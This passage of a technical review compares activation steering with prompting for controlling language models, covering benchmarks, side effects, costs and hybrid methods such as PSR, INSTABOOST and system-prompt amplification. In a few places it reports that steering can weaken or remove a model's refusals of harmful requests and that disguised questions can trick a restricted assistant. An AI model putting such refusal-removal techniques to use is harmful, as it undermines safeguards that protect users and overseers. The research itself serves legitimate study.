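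Higher scores have appeared outside the leaderboard. On Gemma-2 2B, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a trained module called a shift adapter. On the same model, AxBench's prompts had scored 0.71, but LoRA with the usual training had scored only about 0.72 in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The two LoRA scores differ by more than many of the gaps between methods, so scores from separate papers are a poor guide to which method is best.

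Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) report the highest figures, in *MetaSteer*. They ran their own prompting baseline on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters, and MetaSteer beat it on all six. The gain ranged from 0.06 on Qwen3-4B to 0.65 on Llama-3.2-3B. On Gemma-2 9B, MetaSteer scored 1.52 and the baseline scored 1.24.

These numbers are so high partly because of the order in which the ratings were combined and averaged. AxBench combines the ratings for each answer, then averages the results. The MetaSteer totals match the reverse order. Suppose one answer gets 2, 2 and 2, and another misses the concept and gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's order gives scores of 2 and 0, which average 1. Averaging first gives 1, 2 and 2, which combine to 1.5, so an answer that misses the concept lowers the total much less. MetaSteer would probably still lead on most of the models with AxBench's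 order, since its average concept rating was higher on all six. On Gemma-2 2B, it was 1.42, compared with 0.74 for prompting.

MetaSteer also differs greatly from a fixed steering vector. It trains small matrices added to the attention weights at every layer, using pairs of answers from thousands of AxBench-style concepts. The trained matrices stay the same for every new concept, so the input has to specify which concept is wanted. In effect, MetaSteer trains a model to follow one kind of request more forcefully. The answers then become less relevant to the user's instruction, with relevance ratings falling on five of the six models, from 1.80 to 1.58 on Gemma-2 9B. Jafari and colleagues also found that MetaSteer can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

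A method's gain depends on how much quality a developer will give up. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on 50 AxBench concepts and three models by counting only the concepts that reached a minimum rating for both fluency and relevance. A minimum of 1.0 changed little. Above 1.2, the gains shrank quickly, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects. At 1.7, no concept passed for every method, so the methods could not be compared.

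### Side effects and other languages

AxBench's score covers fluency and relevance but doesn't measure whether a steered model can still do arithmetic. Yang and colleagues built a wider test, SteerScope, and reran 23 methods on AxBench's concepts with both Gemma-2 models. They measured 11 side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and refusals, and averaged them into one figure. A value of 0.10 means the 11 measures got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

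Some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. The best-known of these is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt. It raised the concept rating on the 9-billion-weight model by 1.30 points but had side effects of 0.12. On either model, any steering method that produced more of the concept than the prompt also caused more side effects.

Weighting all 11 measures equally hardly affects this result. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for each model and checked whether any method beat the prompt on both counts. With all weightings equally likely, more than 99.8% of the draws produced no such method. When a few measures dominated the average, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

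This makes the prompt a good default, but not the best choice for every purpose. A developer who needs the concept in nearly every answer might accept a loss in mathematics that users will never notice. Steering strength can be increased for that purpose, while this test used only one version of the prompt. The wording of a prompt also matters, since a fixed one-sentence instruction filled in with the concept's name did clearly worse than an instruction that a language model wrote for each concept.

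SteerScope also tests domain shift. The training examples were in English, and Yang and colleagues then gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for Gemma-2 2B on 50 concepts, compared with the unsteered model in the same language. The last column is the share of the improvement in AxBench's combined score that remained after the change of language.

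| Method | Gain in concept rating: English | Other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| One-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |
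| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The vectors still inserted the concept in the new languages about as often as in English, but the rest of the answer became less relevant to the question and, for most methods, less fluent. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss this decline.

The standard for a good answer stayed the same in every language, so the prompt's advantage might not carry over to a domain where the standard changes and nobody can state the new one.

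Steering looks better when judged by how much data it needs. Difference of means kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples per concept, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed many more to approach their full scores. However, difference of means had a much smaller full effect than either of them. HyperSteer also needed few examples per concept, but its network had already been trained on many other concepts.

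### Running costs

*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) disputes a common claim in steering papers, that steering is a more efficient alternative to prompting. The claim rests on the fact that adding a vector takes almost no computation, while a prompt takes up room in every request. Wu is a steering researcher and the first author of both AxBench and the RePS paper.

Every token takes up the same amount of memory in the model's store of attention keys and values. If a prompt has $x$ tokens and the whole context has $C$, including the user's text and the answer so far, the prompt's share of that memory is

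$$\frac{x}{C}.$$

A 100-token prompt makes up 2.4% of a 4,096-token context, as does a 400-token prompt in a 16,384-token context. The prompt accounts for the same share of the attention computation over stored tokens, and for a smaller share of the total computation, because attention is only one part of it. Removing a short prompt therefore saves very little in a long conversation, or when a model reasons at length before answering. This conclusion does not depend on Wu's percentages for computation, which differ between the post's text and its table.

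When requests are short, the prompt can make up most of what the model processes. The shop that sorts customer messages might use a 300-token prompt, with worked examples, for 50-token messages and one-word answers, so the prompt would be about 85% of the tokens. The shop's software can store the prompt's keys and values and reuse them, which avoids most of the repeated work, but an equally effective steering vector would still need less computation.

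A steering vector takes more work to set up than a prompt. AxBench tested 14 strengths on ten instructions, which means generating 140 answers for each concept. If each of the three ratings needs a separate judgement, that requires 420 calls to the judge for a single layer. Wu adds that somebody has to store the vectors and build them into the software that serves the model.

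## Methods that combine prompts with other interventions

A developer can combine a prompt with a steering vector. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 start from a written instruction, then change the model's hidden states, attention or token probabilities so that it follows the instruction more closely. Others steer only near the start of the text, as a prompt does, to preserve the model's other abilities. All of these methods need an open-weight model.

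### A prompt written as a change to hidden states

An instruction affects an answer by changing the hidden states of the answer's tokens, and a program can measure that change. In the procedure that Heyman and Vandeputte use, a model first answers a question with the instruction in its prompt. The program then runs the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracts:

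$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}},$$

where $i$ counts the tokens of the answer. If $\Delta_i$ were the same for every token, a constant steering vector could replace the prompt exactly. Because a prompt's influence varies so much from token to token, a constant vector also pushes on many tokens that the prompt would have left almost unchanged.

Their alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction $z$ but varies the strength from token to token:

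$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z.$$

The vector $w$ and the number $b$ form a small probe of the current hidden state $h$. If $h \cdot w + b$ is 3 on one token and −1 on the next, then at $\alpha = 1$ the method adds $3z$ to the first token and nothing to the second. The design is modeled on attention, in which an instruction's influence also depends on a dot product with the current token's hidden state.

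PSR requires training, and its training data comes from prompts that worked. For each personality trait, a model answered 20 questions under five instructions, ten times each, and only the answers that passed the two LLM judges went into the training data. Gradient training then adjusted $w$, $b$ and $z$, with the main model frozen, until the hidden states without the instruction came close to those with it.

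The table shows how strongly three models displayed a trait, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three traits that included sycophancy. To make the comparison fair, Heyman and Vandeputte set each method's strength so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones:

| Method | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
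| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

PSR at every layer beat the prompt on all three models, though by only about a point on the two Llama models. Varying the steering strength clearly helped when PSR acted at one layer, but constant vectors did nearly as well when it acted at every layer, which suggests that much of the gain came from imitating the prompt throughout the model. PSR also scored higher than prompting on AxBench's two Gemma-2 models, but its answers on the smaller model were less relevant to the question.

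The largest gains came from using PSR and a prompt together. With the prompt alone, Mistral-7B followed 61.8% of formatting instructions, which a program can check. Adding a one-layer version of PSR raised this to 85.5%. The same addition raised Gemma-2 9B's share from 85.7% to 93.1%. Coherence fell by six points on Mistral and hardly changed on Gemma.

A single direction was not enough for some instructions. For several types, training barely reduced the gap between the hidden states produced with PSR and those produced with the prompt, and Heyman and Vandeputte got better results by training PSR to make the prompted answers more probable instead. A single direction also cannot represent a number, as in "Include two sections", which a prompt can specify without any preparation. PSR needs new training for each kind of instruction.

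### Evidence and prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation of why prompts and vectors work well together. They treat both as ways of changing a model's belief in a concept, meaning the probability $p$ that it answers in line with that concept. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the prior, which is the belief the model starts with. The two effects add up in the log odds:

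$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $\gamma$ scale the effect of each intervention. The exponent $1-\delta$ is below 1 because each extra example adds less than the one before.

Suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. The formula then gives these probabilities:

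| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Steering at strength 1 reduces the number of examples needed in the prompt for a 50% probability of the behaviour from 36 to 16. The same amount of steering has little effect when the probability is near 0 or 1 and a large effect in between, so behaviour can change suddenly as the combined effect of the examples and steering approaches a threshold.

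Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. The prompts contained up to 128 questions already answered in the style of a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the average probabilities at others. The correlation between the predicted and measured values was 0.98.

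If the account holds more widely, a prompt that almost works may need only weak steering, which damages the text less. Braun and colleagues found this pattern for sentiment in their summarisation study. The account also implies that an assistant near the threshold could change its behaviour abruptly as a conversation grows longer.

The evidence covers only cases where the concept is either present or absent, the prompt consists of examples rather than instructions, and the vector is a difference of means. The formula predicts averages better than single answers and fails at high steering strengths. Steering also had no clear effect on some models. Bigelow and colleagues suggest one explanation, that steering cannot change a model's belief in a concept it does not represent. A hospital's own standard for a good answer could be such a concept.

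### More attention to the instruction

A model may neglect an instruction because the other tokens in a long prompt receive most of the attention. INSTABOOST, short for Instruction Attention Boosting, corrects this directly. At every layer and in every attention head, it multiplies the weight on each of the instruction's tokens by a number $M$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$a_j' = \frac{m_j\, a_j}{\sum_k m_k\, a_k}, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} M & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the instruction,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

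Suppose a prompt has one instruction token with 20% of the attention and one question token with 80%. Multiplying the instruction's weight by $M = 4$ gives $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, the same as the question's, so after rescaling each has 50%. With $M = 16$, the instruction gets 80% and the question 20%. The method needs no training or contrasting examples, but the developer has to choose $M$.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compared INSTABOOST with other attention methods, latent steering and a plain instruction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering had its main advantage on tasks that involved removing the model's refusals, where INSTABOOST also did far better than a plain instruction.

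One of the other attention methods is SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, designed to keep attention to an instruction from falling too low. These are the success rates on the remaining kinds of task, in percent:

| Kind of task | Instruction alone | Best steering method | SpotLight | INSTABOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 86.0 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
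| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 52.7 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Answering questions | 62.5 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 64.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

The instruction beat the best steering method in every row, though for question answering the gap was within the margin of error. INSTABOOST improved on the instruction for personas and emotions but not for the other two kinds of task. The comparison with steering is less informative because some steering methods worked very badly. On personas, a random vector succeeded 25.5% of the time and the difference of means only 1.5%.

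Raising a model's attention to the instruction too far can make it neglect the question. Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to sound sad and asked it how it defined art. At a high setting, SpotLight made the model express sadness and ignore the question, whereas with INSTABOOST at $M = 19$ the model still answered. A steering vector at high strength produced repetitive nonsense.

The two attention methods differ because they set the multiplier differently. SpotLight's multiplier is a target share of attention divided by the instruction's current share. If 1% of a token's attention goes to the instruction and the target is 30%, the multiplier is 30, even though attention to the question may have been useful for that token. INSTABOOST with $M = 4$ would raise the same 1% to only about 4%.

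All 15 tasks involved behaviours that a short instruction can express. Guardieiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for abstract tasks that need longer instructions, or for tasks unlike anything in the model's training data.

### A dial for the system prompt

A model can also fail to follow an instruction because training has made it too helpful. Asked to play a six-year-old and give the melting point of iron, it may reply "1,538 degrees Celsius". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, amplify the system prompt at the level of token probabilities. At each step, the program runs the model once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and combines the logits:

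$$z' = z_{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}}).$$

The formula resembles DExperts, but one model under two prompts takes the place of the trained expert and anti-expert, so the method is training-free.

Suppose the only possible first words are "Really", as in "Really hot!", and "1,538". The child prompt gives them logits of 2 and 3, while the default prompt gives them 0 and 5. With the child prompt alone, "Really" has a probability of 27%. At $\alpha = 1$, the logit of "Really" rises to 4 and that of "1,538" falls to 1, so the probability of "Really" rises to 95%.

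Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On IFEval's exact instructions, an amplification strength of 1 raised strict accuracy by 1.1 to 8.5 points, but at a strength of 2, four of the five models did worse than without amplification. Behaviour that conflicts with a model's training needed stronger amplification. When told to imitate a student who was weak at mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B still solved 91% of the problems. At a strength of 2 it solved 11%, but its accuracy when imitating a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

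In a test on one small model, amplification also made the exact wording of the prompt matter less. With five versions of the same system prompt, accuracy on IFEval ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% with it. The version that scored lowest without amplification scored highest with it.

A hospital might want its pharmacy assistant to refuse questions on other subjects. The researchers tested this kind of restriction in 21 domains. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where a disguised question is one written to trick the model into answering:

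| Prompt used for contrast | Strength | Suitable questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 18% | 1% |
| Default assistant | 1 | 73% | 61% | 15% |
| Default assistant | 2 | 44% | 81% | 30% |
| "Overly helpful" assistant | 2 | 97% | 55% | 4% |
| "Overly helpful" assistant | 3 | 96% | 63% | 5% |

Contrast with the default prompt made the model refuse many legitimate questions as well. The last two rows replace the default prompt with one describing the fault, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. This change kept nearly all the legitimate answers but removed most of the protection against disguised questions. A developer therefore gets better control by naming the unwanted behaviour, but must know what that behaviour is beforehand.

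Running the model with two prompts roughly doubles the computation. Dong and colleagues describe the method as a "multiplier" for good prompts, not a replacement for them.

### Steering only near the start

Ordinary steering changes the hidden states of every token the model writes, including those where it does arithmetic or recalls a fact. A prompt-only steering vector changes the hidden states of only a few prompt tokens. As with ActAdd, the change affects later tokens through attention.

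Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, found that steering only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt was enough. They also trained the steering strength together with the direction, so developers don't have to search for the right strength for every new concept. On AxBench, the best version scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-32B but lower on Gemma-2 9B.

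They then steered models towards unrelated concepts while the models solved arithmetic word problems in prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The steering score is AxBench's combined score:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B: problems solved | Steering score | Qwen2.5-32B: problems solved | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
| Prompt | 61.0% | 1.03 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector on the whole text | 5.6% | 0.70 | 6.9% | 0.90 |
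| Vector on the prompt only | 50.3% | 0.39 | 79.2% | 1.08 |

Applying the vector only to the prompt avoided most of the arithmetic. On the small model, however, altering four tokens had little effect in such a long context, and the written prompt did better on every measure in the table. The vectors did better when a user's message told the model to avoid the concept. Vectors applied to the whole text were the hardest to override this way, and prompting was the easiest.

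*Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026) gives an example of how steering the whole text, rather than only the prompt, can damage an answer. A model steered towards video and multimedia was asked about a printed book and described it as containing videos. With prompt-only steering, it said that people make videos about the book's ideas. Bao also trained vectors to help Llama-7B answer yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 38% to 63%, but guessing would score about 50%, so much of the gain probably came from putting answers in the right form. Fine-tuning with LoRA reached 68.9%, and Bao concludes that such vectors probably cannot teach a model new knowledge about a task.

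Prefix steering is simpler because it reuses ordinary steering vectors. Zhu and Zhu apply a vector to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. They tested it on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and lowered the models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics less.

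Ordinary vectors work here, which is somewhat surprising because Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for a whole-text vector differs from the best direction for a prompt-only one. The tasks may explain this, since the first few words can determine whether an answer is polite or a refusal, while in AxBench the model must work an unrelated concept into its answer. Zhu and Zhu also chose a new strength for each duration, so stronger steering on one token could partly make up for a shorter intervention.

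The opening words are only part of the explanation, however. In two of the tasks, the vector controlled whether a mathematical answer appeared in a box or in plain text, and the effect lasted through all the reasoning before the answer. Zhu and Zhu do not know whether the altered hidden states or the generated text carries the effect that far.

Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. The two formatting tasks are equally easy to describe, but the models seem to box answers by default, so the plain-text instruction has to override that default. The weak-student experiment supports this explanation. These methods are most useful when a developer can state a requirement clearly but the model tends not to follow it.

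### When the instruction leaves something out

Making a model follow an underspecified prompt more closely does not supply the missing instructions, and can make the omission worse. Suppose the pharmacy's system prompt asks for concise answers and does not mention kidneys. A word that would begin a question about the patient's kidneys might have a logit of 1 under the default prompt and 0.5 under the pharmacy's, because a question makes the exchange longer. Contrasting the two prompts at a strength of 2 lowers the logit to $0.5 + 2 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.5$, which makes the assistant less likely to ask the question.

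INSTABOOST has the same limitation because the prompt contains no words about kidneys for it to direct attention to. It would give more attention to "concise" and less to the doctor's question, which may mention the patient's age or illness.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction such as "act like a child" leaves much unsaid, and that users cannot realistically list every constraint. Amplifying the instruction strengthens whatever the model already associates with it. That may be enough for a child's voice, which appears in many stories, but the model has no such associations for a rule that only one hospital uses.

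PSR may offer a way around this, because it learns from selected answers as well as from the prompt that produced them. Pharmacists could select the answers that happened to ask about kidney function, even though no instruction required it. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test this, since their judges looked for traits that someone had already named. The pharmacists would also still have to see enough questions about medicines such as gabapentin.
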